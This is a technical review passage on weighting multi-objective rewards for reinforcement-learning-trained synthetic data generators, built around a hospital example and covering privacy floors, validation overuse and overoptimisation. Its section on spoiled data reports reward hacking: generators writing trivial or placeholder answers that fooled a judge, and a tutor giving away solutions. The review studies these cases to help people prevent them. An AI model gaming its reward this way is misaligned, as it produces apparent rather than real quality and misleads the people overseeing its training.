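The hospital cannot tell from the weights alone which measure will drive training. PPO learns from differences in reward between outputs, so a measure that hardly varies has little influence even if its weight is large. Suppose that, across datasets from the same generator, utility has a standard deviation of 0.015 and fidelity 0.05. The weighted terms then have standard deviations of 0.8 × 0.015 = 0.012 and 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.010, so utility has only slightly more influence than fidelity despite having four times the weight.

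The hospital could standardise both measures by subtracting each one's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. A then leads by two standard deviations in utility and trails by three in fidelity, so A has the higher combined score only when the utility weight is above 0.6.

| Utility weight | A's lead, raw measures | A's lead, standardised measures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.060 | −0.5 |
| 0.8 | −0.006 | +1.0 |
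| 0.9 | +0.012 | +1.5 |

At 0.8, standardising reverses the result. Raw weights are better if the hospital can say how much fidelity it would trade for utility, such as five points for one. If it only knows roughly how important each measure is, standardised weights are better, though they still imply an exchange rate. With equal weights, one point of utility here would be worth 3.3 points of fidelity.

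*MO-GRPO* (2025) normalises each objective so that none dominates because of its scale. Recalculating the standard deviations for every batch, however, keeps changing the objectives' relative weights, and dividing by a very small standard deviation magnifies noise, as it does in GRPO. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) avoids this by estimating each reward's mean and standard deviation before GRPO starts and then keeping them fixed. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) divides all the advantages by one common number, which keeps the size of the updates stable without changing the objectives' relative weights.

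### Weights hidden in the measures

A reward without visible weights still has a price. Schiavone and Li subtracted a change in entropy from a change in accuracy, which gives both a weight of 1 although their units differ. Das, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *SynRL*, did something similar with records from clinical trials. Their generator, a neural network called TVAE, takes a real patient $x$ and produces a synthetic counterpart $\hat x$. PPO then fine-tunes it with the reward

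$$r=s-\lVert x-\hat x\rVert_1.$$

The utility term $s$ is a Shapley value. It measures how much a synthetic record improves a model's score on real patients, averaged over the sets of other synthetic records it could join. Calculating it exactly would take a vast number of training runs, so Das and colleagues used a shortcut that works for nearest-neighbour models. They tested the final data with random forests, so the reward was a proxy for the random forests' score. The second term sums the differences between the two records across all columns. A per-record penalty, $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, discourages drift from the original generator.

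All three terms have a coefficient of 1. Das and colleagues don't explain this choice or report any experiment in which they removed or reweighted a term.

The terms in the reward probably have very different scales. The Shapley values of all the records add up to the model's total gain over having no data. The breast cancer trial had 969 patients and the score is at most 1, so records in a synthetic dataset of the same size would have an average Shapley value of about 0.001 or less. One wrong entry in any of the 57 yes-or-no columns incurs a penalty of 1. Unless the program rescales the terms, which the paper does not mention, PPO was mainly training the generator to reproduce real patient records.

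Utility improved on all four datasets. The AUC rose from 0.89 to 0.91, from 0.54 to 0.58 and from 0.65 to 0.67 on three of them, and on the fourth the squared error in predicting breathing rate fell from 6.25 to 4.99. The gains in AUC are smaller than the variation between cross-validation folds, and without an ablation (a test with one part removed) it is unclear whether the Shapley term caused them.

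The reward contains no privacy term, and an exact copy of a patient would incur no distance penalty. On the melanoma data, the risk that an attacker could infer a patient's attributes rose from 0.099 to 0.145. That generator had 200 rounds of reinforcement learning, while the other three, whose risk fell, had between 2 and 50. One dataset is weak evidence, but rewarding closeness to real patients could well increase this risk.

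Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Make LLM Learn to Synthesize from Streaming Experiences through Feedback*, do use an explicit weight. Their method, SynLearner, trains a language model with GRPO to write examples for a series of text-classification tasks. The reward is

$$r=\lambda\,Q+(1-\lambda)\,e^{-kD}.$$

$Q$ is the quality of one text, itself a weighted sum of scores for format, fluency and relevance to the intended label. $D$ measures how similar the text is to others in the batch.

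The constant $k$ acts as a hidden weight on diversity. If similarity ranges from 0.3 to 0.9, the diversity score falls from 0.74 to 0.41 when $k=1$, but only from 0.97 to 0.91 when $k=0.1$. Lowering $k$ therefore reduces the influence of diversity about sixfold with $\lambda$ unchanged. GRPO may reduce it further if the batch is also the group it compares, because each text then gets credit for lowering the others' diversity scores, the problem Gao and colleagues identified.

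The paper does not give the value of $\lambda$ or the quality weights. Hu and colleagues chose their settings by "empirical validation" and refer readers to their code. They report no results for different values of $\lambda$.

### Removing a term and changing its weight

Hu and colleagues removed terms from the reward one at a time. For each task, they trained a classifier on 4,000 real and 4,000 synthetic examples, then tested it on 7,600 real ones. The reward did not include this classifier's accuracy, but its relevance score used the probability that a separate classifier gave to the intended label. The table shows the accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over the four tasks.

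| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Complete | 69.8% |
| Without fluency | 68.3% |
| Without diversity | 68.2% |
| Without format | 67.9% |
| Without relevance | 67.8% |
| No reinforcement learning | 66.7% |

Every term seems to help. The losses from removing each one add up to 6.8 points, more than twice the 3.1 points that reinforcement learning added in total, so they do not measure each term's share of the benefit. The terms apparently work better together. On the hardest change of task, to judging whether one sentence follows from another, training without the relevance term gave 78.2 per cent, no better than the 78.3 per cent without reinforcement learning.

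*DISCO-TAB* (Ilaty, Shirazi and colleagues, 2026) trains GPT-2 to write patient records, using a reward that combines the scores of four discriminators. One checks individual tokens, such as the digits of a laboratory value. The "sentence" discriminator checks single statements, such as "Gender is Male". The feature discriminator checks pairs of strongly correlated columns, and the last one checks the whole row. The reward for PPO is the weighted sum of the four scores, given only when the row is complete, so every token in a row shares the same reward.

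The four weights are equal in all the experiments, and the paper does not report trying others. The ablation trains random forests on the synthetic data and tests them on real data. It reports their F1 score, averaged over nine datasets, as a percentage of the complete system's score.

| Reward | Relative performance |
|---|---|
| All four discriminators | 100% |
| Without feature pairs | 98.6% |
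| Without tokens | 97.2% |
| Without sentences | 96.0% |
| Without rows | 91.1% |
| Rows only | 86.9% |

Measures with equal weights thus had unequal effects. Removing three discriminators together lowered the score by 13.1 points, whereas the losses from removing them one at a time add up to only 8.2. When only one is missing, the others may partly make up for it. The table gives no error bars, so the order of the smaller effects is uncertain.

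A study without reinforcement learning tested the size of a weight more directly. Massoli and Spagnuolo (2026), in *An Energy-Driven Framework For Privacy-Aware Synthetic Data Generation*, generated 110,000 candidate records from an artificial hospital-triage dataset. A search program then chose 9,000 of them, swapping records in and out to minimise

$$H=F_{\text{gap}}+\lambda_U\,\big|\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{syn}}-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{real}}\big|.$$

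$F_{\text{gap}}$ is the average of 20 differences between the real and synthetic distributions. The other term compares how accurately a fixed random forest predicts the diagnosis in synthetic and in real records. The table gives averages over three runs of the longest search.

| Utility weight $\lambda_U$ | Fidelity gap | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0173 | 0.344 |
| 0.5 | 0.0280 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.0279 | 0 |
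| 2 | 0.0279 | 0 |

Removing the utility term left a large accuracy gap, but halving or doubling its weight had no clear effect. This is probably because improving utility reduced fidelity very little. Closing an accuracy gap of 0.344 increased the fidelity gap by only 0.0107, or about 0.03 per unit of accuracy. All three positive weights were far above that ratio, and once the accuracy gap is zero, a larger weight can't improve it further. Weights around 0.03 would have been a more informative test.

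The gap may also exaggerate the harm of leaving out the utility term. The random forest scored 0.750 on the real records because it had trained on them. Three other classifiers trained on the same records scored only 0.44 to 0.48 on new real ones. The forest's 0.407 on records chosen without the utility term is therefore not far from what it might score on new patients.

Forcing it up to 0.750 probably made the diagnosis too predictable. In the main run, the average fidelity gap fell from 0.062 to 0.028, but the gap for the link between diagnosis and physical activity rose from 0.029 to 0.096. Massoli and Spagnuolo did not train classifiers on the records chosen without the utility term, so their experiment does not show whether the term made the data more useful.

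### Gates for impossible records

A weighted sum lets a high score on one measure make up for a low score on another. That is reasonable for small losses of fidelity, but no other merit should make up for a pregnant man. A validity gate multiplies the reward instead:

$$R=V\,(w_U U+w_F F+w_D D).$$

$V$ is 1 if a record passes every check and 0 if it fails any. *Optimsyn* gates its influence reward in this way and adds a small penalty for failures. When one reward covers a whole dataset, $V$ can be the share of valid records, so a dataset with 10 per cent impossible patients loses 10 per cent of its reward.

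A gate requires rules that can be checked and a starting generator that passes them reasonably often. If every output fails, all the rewards are zero and the generator learns nothing. DISCO-TAB has no gate. Its paper credits the sentence discriminator with catching records of pregnant men, but that discriminator receives one statement at a time, so it cannot detect a conflict between two statements.

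DISCO-TAB does multiply its reward, but to favour rare outcomes. If $N_y$ of the $N$ real records have outcome $y$ and there are $C$ possible outcomes, the factor is

$$W_y=1+\alpha\max\left(0,\log\frac{N}{N_y\,C}\right).$$

If 10 per cent of the hospital's patients are readmitted and $\alpha=1$, the factor is 2.6 for readmitted patients and 1 for the others. A readmitted patient with a realism score of 0.4 then gets a higher reward than one with a perfect score who was not readmitted.

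The discriminators limit this, because patients of one kind begin to look synthetic when the generator produces too many of them. If a perfect discriminator provided the whole score, readmitted and non-readmitted patients would earn equal rewards once about 35 per cent of the synthetic patients were readmitted. That share might help a classifier recognise readmissions, but it would also make the classifier overstate the risk of readmission.

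Ilaty and colleagues chose $\alpha$ in a small validation sweep but do not give its value. Removing the factor lowered relative performance to 89.8 per cent, a larger drop than removing any one discriminator caused.

### A floor for privacy

With a weighted sum, a large enough gain in accuracy can make up for revealing a patient's record. The patient is harmed and may get none of the benefit. Data-protection rules also tend to set a minimum standard regardless of how useful the data are. The hospital should therefore require a minimum level of privacy and maximise the other measures subject to it.

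DISCO-TAB's evaluation shows how an average can hide a privacy problem. It averages four scores with equal weight: 0.875 for obeying logical rules, 0.984 for preserving correlations, 0.992 for staying within the range of the real data and 0.230 for keeping a minimum distance from real patients. The average is 0.77, even though 77 per cent of the synthetic records were too close to a real one.

The same closeness may have inflated DISCO-TAB's utility. Random forests trained on its synthetic heart-failure patients had a perfect F1 score of 1.000. In *PSyGenTAB* (Ilaty, Shirazi and colleagues, 2026), random forests trained on the real records of a heart-failure dataset of the same size scored 0.86. If DISCO-TAB's synthetic data contained near copies of the test patients, that would explain why forests trained on it scored higher than those trained on real data.

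A privacy weight can also reward synthetic records for being too far from the real data. In DISCO-TAB's comparison, the diffusion model TabDDPM produced heart-failure records at a distance of 4,831 from the closest real ones, compared with 1.27 for DISCO-TAB. TabDDPM's F1 score was only 0.665. A large weight on distance would favour its records even though they don't resemble those of any real patient.

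In addition, some good compromises cannot win under any weights:

| Generator | Utility | Privacy |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.84 | 0.40 |
| Y | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Z | 0.78 | 0.90 |

X beats Y whenever utility has at least five times the weight of privacy, and Z beats Y whenever utility has less than fifteen times the weight of privacy. Every weighting meets at least one of these conditions, so Y never wins. If the hospital requires privacy of at least 0.55, X is excluded and Y wins because it has higher utility than Z.

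A Lagrange multiplier turns the floor into a reward for PPO. The program maximises $U+\lambda P$ and adjusts the multiplier $\lambda$ after each outer step:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(P_{\min}-P)\big).$$

If the floor is 0.90, the measured privacy is 0.86 and $\eta$ is 5, $\lambda$ rises by 0.2. It keeps rising until privacy reaches the floor, and falls when privacy exceeds the floor. The reward is still a weighted sum at any one moment, so training could alternate between X and Z without settling on Y. Adding a penalty on the squared privacy shortfall can fix that.

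PSyGenTAB uses such a penalty, in what is called an augmented Lagrangian. It minimises

$$(1-U)+\lambda(P_{\min}-P)+\frac{\mu}{2}(P_{\min}-P)^2,$$

and increases $\mu$ while privacy is below the floor. As printed, the squared term also penalises privacy above the floor. With a floor of 0.8, a generator at 0.9 would incur the same squared penalty as one at 0.7. The usual remedy is to make the penalty zero once the requirement is met with enough room to spare.

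In the main version of the experiments, Ilaty and colleagues left the trained table generator REaLTabFormer unchanged and adjusted only how randomly it sampled. The privacy score reached the floor of 0.8 on only one of eleven datasets, and that dataset had also scored 0.83 without the constraint. Compared with ordinary sampling, the privacy score rose on four datasets, fell on five and stayed the same on two. Two sampling controls may be too few to meet the floor. The results for a second generator, CTAB-GAN+, are hard to interpret because the paper's text and table disagree. For breast cancer, the privacy score is 0.24 in the text and 0.56 in the table.

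The privacy score itself was a weighted combination, which lets one kind of protection make up for the lack of another. On US census data the score improved from 0.30 to 0.48, and the number of exact copies fell from eight to three. But the average distance from a synthetic record to the closest real one fell from 0.13 to 0.07, and the AUC of one membership-inference attack rose from 0.59 to 0.74.

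The hospital should instead set separate limits, such as no exact copies and a maximum success rate for the strongest attack it can run. These attacks can use its 300 training patients as members and its 150 validation patients as non-members. Before releasing any data, the hospital should repeat the attacks with the 150 test patients as non-members, since the generator may have adapted to the validation patients. If no version passes, it should not release the data, however large $\lambda$ has become.

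Massoli and Spagnuolo's program rejected any candidate that exactly matched a training record and penalized other candidates less the further they were from the training records. The main release contained no exact matches, and membership attacks did no better than chance. But the final selection had no term for diversity, and the number of duplicates among its records rose from 50 to 148.

### Keeping several trade-offs

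The hospital does not have to choose one set of weights before training. It can save every version of the generator that no other version matches or beats on all measures. It would keep A and B, as well as X, Y and Z, but discard a generator with a utility of 0.78 and a fidelity of 0.69 because A is better on both. Researchers call the saved versions a Pareto set. A doctor and a privacy officer can then compare actual generators instead of debating weights.

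This works best with few measures. If 20 candidates have unrelated scores, about 4 of them will typically remain with two measures and 11 with four. Noise also increases the number that remain, because a validation score that is high by chance can keep a poor generator in the set. It is therefore better to apply the privacy floor before comparing the candidates.

Covering a range of trade-offs usually requires training with several sets of weights, which is practical for the hospital but not for a project like SOAR. *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead trains on examples labelled with the weights that produced them. It rescales each reward by comparing examples with similar weights, so that differences in scale do not distort the comparison.

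### Setting the weights and finding what drives training

The hospital could set up its reward as follows:

1. Decide what cannot be traded. Impossible records call for a gate and privacy for a floor. Test the starting generator to see how far it is from passing both.
2. Generate about 20 datasets from the starting generator and record the mean and standard deviation of each measure. Train several classifiers on each dataset to find out how much of the variation in utility is noise. Keep these figures fixed during training.
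3. Name a price in ordinary units. If one point of utility is worth five points of fidelity, the raw weights are 0.833 and 0.167. If nobody can name a price, standardise the measures with the fixed figures and start with equal weights.
4. Run short searches with very different weights, for example zero, a tenth of the starting value, the starting value and ten times as much. Compare the results on the validation set and keep the test set for the end.
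5. Record every measure separately during training, and calculate how much each contributes to the differences in reward.

For a measure $r_j$ with weight $w_j$, that contribution is

$$\text{share}_j=\frac{w_j\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_j,R)}{\mathrm{Var}(R)}.$$

$\mathrm{Cov}$ is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together, and $\mathrm{Var}$ is the variance. The shares add to 1. A negative share means the measure tends to fall when the total reward rises.

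In the example with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the weighted utility and fidelity terms had standard deviations of 0.012 and 0.010. If the two measures are uncorrelated, utility accounts for 59 per cent of the variance in reward. But suppose that retraining the classifier on the same dataset gives a standard deviation of 0.012 in utility before weighting. The real differences between datasets then have a standard deviation of only 0.009, since utility's total before weighting is 0.015 and $0.015^2-0.012^2=0.009^2$. With the noise removed, fidelity accounts for about two thirds of the variance in reward, despite its weight of 0.2.

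The hospital can also look at the updates. RLOO's advantages are weighted sums of the advantages for each measure, so the policy gradient, before clipping, is a sum of one part per measure. The longest part has the most effect on that update, though with few datasets it may be mostly noise. If two parts repeatedly point in opposite directions, the measures conflict and the hospital has to decide which matters more.

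These calculations show which terms in the reward influence the generator, but a term may do so without making the data more useful. To test whether a term helps, the hospital has to repeat the search without it, using several random seeds, and compare classifiers trained on data generated with and without the term. If their scores on real patients do not differ, and the term does not protect anything else the hospital needs, the hospital can leave it out.

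## How optimising the reward can spoil the data

A generator's reward can rise while its data stay the same or get worse. Researchers have observed generators exploiting a flawed reward and producing less varied data. Most of the direct evidence for the other failures in this section comes from work on related problems, such as tuning ordinary models, compressing datasets and fine-tuning language models, so we can only infer how much those failures matter for generators trained by reinforcement learning.

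### Overusing the validation set

Suppose the hospital generates 200 equally good datasets, each producing a classifier with a true accuracy of 80 per cent. It scores every classifier on 500 patients, and the errors in the scores are independent. The standard error is 1.8 points, and the highest of 200 scores is typically about 2.7 standard errors above the true accuracy. The highest score will therefore be about 85 per cent. With 5,000 patients, it would be about 81.6 per cent.

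In practice the hospital tests every classifier on the same patients. Much of the error is therefore common to all the scores and cancels when the scores are compared, as it does in SOAR. Only patients on whom the classifiers disagree can make one dataset look better than another. The last column of the table assumes that any two classifiers disagree on 10 per cent of patients.

| Validation patients | Best of 200, independent errors | Best of 200, shared patients |
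|---|---|---|
| 150 | 89.0% | 85.0% |
| 500 | 84.9% | 82.7% |
| 5,000 | 81.6% | 80.9% |

Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, measured how similar the mistakes of 66 image classifiers are. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85 per cent of images, compared with the 62 per cent expected if their mistakes were independent. A standard calculation shows that about 257,000 models can share a test set of 50,000 images before the risk that any score is off by more than one percentage point exceeds 5 per cent. Taking similarity into account raises that number about fourfold.

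That calculation covers models chosen in advance, whereas a reinforcement-learning loop uses each score to choose what to try next. Suppose 100 classifiers predict readmission by tossing a coin. The best will score about 60 per cent on the 150 validation patients. If the hospital reversed the predictions of every classifier that scored below 50 per cent and then took a majority vote of all 100, the vote would be right for about 74 per cent of the validation patients but only 50 per cent of new ones. Each score contains a little information about the validation patients' outcomes, and the vote combines it. A policy gradient also combines many small differences in score, though the generator can use them only through what the classifier learns from the synthetic data.

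The error from testing $k$ models on $n$ examples generally grows roughly as $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$ if the models are fixed beforehand, but it can grow as fast as $\sqrt{k/n}$ if each choice depends on earlier scores. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes a remedy called Thresholdout, which compares a model's score on the training data with its score on the held-out data. If the two are close, it confirms only that. Otherwise it returns the held-out score with random noise added. Because most answers reveal almost nothing about the held-out examples, the number of safe questions can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, provided that the model does not overfit too often. A second method answers only yes-or-no questions, such as whether accuracy exceeds a certain level. With 150 patients, though, the noise would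 probably hide the small differences between the hospital's datasets.

The effect is often mild in practice. In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) reanalysed a large collection of searches for good model settings. They counted a search as overtuned if its final choice did worse on test data than an earlier choice. About 60 per cent of the searches showed no overtuning, but in 10 per cent the final choice was worse than the first or default setting. These figures exclude searches that hardly improved the test score.

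Overtuning was more common with small datasets, a single validation split and flexible learners such as boosted trees, all of which apply to the hospital. Longer searches also increased the risk, though the increase levelled off. Repeated cross-validation, which averages scores over many different splits, reduced the risk substantially, while early stopping helped only a little. These searches adjusted a limited set of model settings, so a generator that writes whole patient records might overfit more.

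The evidence from training data itself is thinner: the signs of overfitting that Engstrom and colleagues saw, and *Optimsyn*'s possible reuse of MedQA questions.

The usual sign of overfitting to the validation set is that the validation score keeps rising while the score on other patients does not. The hospital can't check this repeatedly on its test set, because the test set would then become a second validation set. It could instead use patients discharged since the search began, who would also be good additions to the validation set. For cross-validation, it would need a separate starting generator for each split, since a generator already trained on a held-out patient could reproduce that patient's record. If neither is possible, it can give the policy fewer settings to control and stop the search sooner.

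### Exploiting a proxy

Some of the rise in a proxy is always noise. If a measured score is the true value plus independent, normally distributed noise, the expected true gain is a fixed share of the measured gain:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true value})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true value})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

When real differences between the hospital's datasets have a standard deviation of 0.009 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.012, the real differences account for 36 per cent of the variance in scores. A dataset that scores three points above average is then, on average, only about 1.1 points better. This kind of error exaggerates progress, but more optimisation still improves the data.

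A proxy can also have errors that the generator learns to seek out, and then quality can fall. The classic measurement is from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They let a large reward model play the part of human judges, trained smaller models to imitate its judgements, and optimised a language model against the imitations. The imitation's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the large model's score followed

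$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d),$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the original language model, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the experiment. If $\alpha$ is three times $\beta$, quality peaks at $d=7.4$ and is back where it started at $d=20$.

Not every imperfect proxy produces this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that is always too high by the same amount, which ranks every output correctly and does no harm. It also describes a prompt change that raised the score for explanation quality from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent by imitating the expected vocabulary, but the model got no better at identifying defects.

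Errors among the highest-scoring outputs do the most damage, because optimisation makes those outputs more common. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) calculated what happens when a proxy ranks some outputs backwards. If the errors were at the top, results looked acceptable at first and then collapsed as the policy moved further from its starting point. If the proxy ranked the best 10 per cent correctly, results soon came close to the ideal despite errors everywhere else. The hospital should therefore check its proxy on the highest-scoring synthetic records, because a proxy that is right about most records can still be wrong about these.

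Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far it is worth optimising a proxy trained on $M$ comparisons. The achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\,K)},$$

where $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. Beyond about $\log M$, more optimisation adds nothing and may do harm. The formula fitted their experiments with language models closely ($R^2$ of 97 to 99 per cent). It implies that more data helps slowly: going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles $\log M$ and raises the achievable gain by only 41 per cent. A validation score is a different kind of proxy, so the hospital cannot read off its own limit from this formula, but it would be surprising if 150 patients could support a very long search.

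#### What a reference penalty can do

*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) derives how far a generator can move from its reference model under a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ if training reaches its optimum. For a reward of 0 or 1, no output can become more than $e^{1/\beta}$ times as probable as under the reference model. This limit is 7.4 for $\beta=0.5$ and 72 billion for $\beta=0.04$, so a small penalty restrains the generator only because training stops long before the optimum.

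Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that the penalty acted much like early stopping. At a given KL divergence, the true score was the same with or without it, though they caution that this could depend on their settings. *GRPO-Guard* (2025), which concerns image generators, notes that a heavy penalty can also slow real improvement. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that the penalty limits the damage a bad proxy can do but does not repair the proxy. Retraining the proxy on new feedback repairs some of its errors, but *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the benefit shrinks with each round.

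KL divergence can also fail to warn that optimising the reward is doing harm. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a language model trained with GRPO on legal questions improved its proxy reward from −0.350 to −0.088 between steps 15 and 45, while its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50 to 33 per cent. The logged KL divergence was still only 0.007. If that figure is a per-token average, as is common with GRPO, the total over a long answer would be much larger, but someone watching only the logged figure would have had little reason to worry. By the end of training, the answers were longer and contained more citations and legal jargon, and accuracy on a larger set of 320 questions had dropped by 43 points.

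#### Generators caught exploiting their rewards

*Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) trains a generator to write false answers for training a detector. The generator received a reward when the detector failed to flag an answer. It learned to write answers that were not false, which filled the training data with wrong labels. After the researchers added checks that each answer was false, the generator began producing trivial answers and refusals, so they had to add a penalty for those too. The hospital's equivalent would be a generator that makes "difficult" patients by giving ordinary ones the wrong outcome.

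In *Debate as Reward* (2026), a generator learned to propose scientific ideas, and a second language model, the judge, scored them by comparing them with the abstract of a real paper. The average reward stayed near zero for six epochs, then rose sharply and settled near 1.0 by epoch 11. The generator had started to write placeholder text such as "your answer here", and the judge, which had access to the abstract, filled in the missing idea and gave it full marks. The researchers discovered this by reading outputs with a perfect reward, and fixed it by changing the judge.

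A sudden jump in reward is a good reason to stop and read the best-scoring outputs. Slower exploitation of the reward is easier to miss, so any proxy needs regular checks against a real learner, just as an influence score does.

### Data that suit only one learner

A reward based on one learner's score may favour data that only that learner can use well. The clearest evidence comes from dataset distillation, which compresses a large dataset into a few synthetic examples, adjusted until a particular network learns well from them. *Generative Dataset Distillation Based on Self-knowledge Distillation* (2025) compares several methods on CIFAR-10 with ten images per class. The table shows the accuracy of four networks trained on images made by two of these methods, DSA and MTT.

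| Method | ConvNet, the usual source network | VGG11 | ResNet18 | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSA | 52.1% | 43.2% | 42.8% | 35.9% |
| MTT | 64.3% | 50.3% | 46.4% | 34.2% |
| MTT's lead | 12.2 | 7.1 | 3.6 | −1.7 |

MTT was far ahead of DSA on the source network but had no advantage on AlexNet, so much of its gain was specific to certain networks. MTT's drop in accuracy from 64.3 to 34.2 per cent is weaker evidence of this, because AlexNet may simply learn less from 100 images.

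*Multimodal Dataset Distillation via Phased Teacher Models* (2026) found a similar problem with image-caption pairs. A retrieval score for data from an earlier method, LoRS, fell from 34.3 to 26.7 with a different text network and to 17.0 with a different image network. *DIVER* (2026) calls weak transfer between architectures a critical limitation of existing distillation methods. It restores recognisable content to distilled images, which improved transfer on every dataset tested.

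Distillation is an extreme case because it can adjust every pixel. A generator that starts from lifelike data and has to produce readable text or plausible patient records probably has fewer ways to exploit one network's peculiarities. Keeping the generator close to its reference model should help for the same reason.

#### A tutor rewarded for a student's progress

Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, trained language models to tutor a frozen student model in mathematics. The student's weights never changed, so it could learn only within a conversation. After each conversation, the student attempted a new variant of the problem, seeing its own notes but not the tutor's words. The main part of the reward was the student's improvement as a share of the possible improvement:

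$$\Delta=\frac{p_{\text{after}}-p_{\text{before}}}{1-p_{\text{before}}}$$

If the student solved 40 per cent of attempts before the lesson and 55 per cent after it, $\Delta$ is 0.25. If the student did worse after the lesson, the drop counted as a plain loss. The tutor received a penalty instead if it made a factual error or gave away the solution.

Macina and colleagues then removed these two gates from the reward of a 4-billion-parameter tutor. The student's gain hardly changed, at 0.23 instead of 0.25, but the tutor gave away the solution in 61 per cent of conversations instead of 31. Its score for teaching quality on a separate benchmark fell from 7.92 to 6.10. The frozen student improved about equally whether it worked out the method or copied it, so good and bad teaching received similar rewards. Macina and colleagues conclude that learning gain is the right objective but insufficient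 on its own. The comparison used one random seed.

The reward also didn't count later benefits. Setting independent work helps students in the long run, but each training episode ended after one problem, and the trained 27-billion-parameter tutor never set any. Short inner loops like SOAR's also risk missing later benefits.

When Macina and colleagues tested their tutors with different students and judges, most of the tutors still outperformed their starting models. However, they warn that training against one frozen student risks fitting the tutor to that student's particular weaknesses, and suggest using several students.

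The hospital can test for this by training other classifiers, such as logistic regression and a random forest, on the final synthetic data. If only the rewarded classifier improves, the data are specific to it, which is acceptable if the hospital will deploy only that classifier. If other people will use the data, the hospital should average the reward over several kinds of classifier and leave at least one kind out of the reward for the final check.

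### Lost variety and neglected groups

Rewarding each output separately encourages repetition, because the generator gets the highest reward by producing its highest-scoring output every time. A KL penalty limits this by an amount that depends on its weight, $\beta$. At the optimum, each output's probability is proportional to its original probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is its reward. Suppose records of two kinds of patient start out equally common and receive rewards of 0.6 and 0.5. With $\beta=0.1$, the first kind ends up as 73 per cent of the data. With $\beta=0.02$, it ends up as 99.3 per cent, even though the second kind's reward is only slightly lower.

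The generators that SOAR rewarded for difficulty showed this failure. Scoring the whole dataset discourages exact repetition, but the generator can still raise that score in ways that harm a small group.

Suppose 10 per cent of the validation patients are on dialysis. A model trained on one synthetic dataset is 82 per cent accurate for other patients and 60 per cent accurate for dialysis patients, so its overall accuracy is 79.8 per cent. With another dataset, the figures are 84 and 50 per cent, and overall accuracy is 80.6 per cent. The generator gets a higher reward for the second dataset, although accuracy for dialysis patients is ten points lower.

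In *Fair Dataset Distillation via Cross-Group Barycenter Alignment*, Moslemi, Hosseini Dashtbayaz and colleagues (2026) measured such gaps in distilled images. For each class, they compared how often a classifier was right for different groups and recorded the largest difference. In one test, most images of some classes were in colour and most images of others were grey. The gap was 49 points after training on all the data and 73 after training on 50 images per class from a standard distillation method.

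Standard distillation matches the average of all the real images in a class, so the larger group dominates the target. If 90 per cent of the images have a value of 0 on some feature and the rest have a value of 10, the target is 1, which is close to the majority and far from the minority. Moslemi and colleagues give each group equal weight, which moves the target to 5. In the colour test, this reduced the gap from 73 to 17 points and raised accuracy from 45 to 58 per cent. The gaps also stayed small when they trained other architectures on the same images.

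Accuracy alone would not always have revealed the problem. On the UTKFace dataset of face photographs, two distillation methods gave accuracies of 71.0 and 70.9 per cent, but their gaps were 52 and 36 points. Distillation does not always widen the gap. On BFFHQ, another face dataset, most of the standard distilled sets gave a smaller gap than the full data did.

The hospital should compare the share of each patient group in the synthetic and real data, count near-duplicates, and report the classifier's accuracy for each group. It could also reward the average of the group scores, or require a minimum score for each group. But with only 15 dialysis patients in the validation set, the accuracy for that group has a standard error of about 13 points. A reward that depends heavily on them would be very noisy, and the generator could easily overfit to those 15 people. Adding more real dialysis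 patients to the validation set would help more than changing the reward formula.

### Leaking private validation records

The generator never sees the validation patients, but their records affect its rewards. If a synthetic dataset helps the classifier predict one unusual patient correctly, it earns a slightly higher score, and the update makes similar datasets more likely. Over many updates, the synthetic data could come to contain patients who resemble that person.

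In the coin-tossing example, 100 scores were enough for the vote to predict 74 per cent of the validation patients' outcomes correctly, without access to any of their records. An accuracy on 150 patients has 151 possible values, so each score can carry at most about 7.2 bits of information. Ten thousand scores could carry up to about 72,000 bits, while recording 150 yes-or-no outcomes takes only 150. Real scores carry much less than the maximum because many repeat the same information.

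*Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy* (2021) shows that a single tuned setting can leak information about the data. In its example, one setting of a classifier was tuned on 40 artificial data points, with and without a few outliers. The best value differed, so an attacker who knew it could infer whether the outliers were in the data. The example shows only that such leaks can happen. A generator with millions of weights could carry far more information than one setting, but this is an inference, and the size of the leak in a reinforcement-learning loop is unknown.

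Differential privacy would have to cover every use of the private records. Training the starting generator privately on the 300 training patients does not protect the 150 validation patients. The guarantee must also cover each reward, the choice of which saved generator to keep, the decision of when to stop, and any tuning of reward weights. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023) recommends tuning on similar public data where possible, and otherwise stating exactly which uses of the private data a guarantee covers. According to *Revisiting Differentially Private Hyper-parameter Tuning* (2024), researchers often count the privacy loss from the final run but not from tuning.

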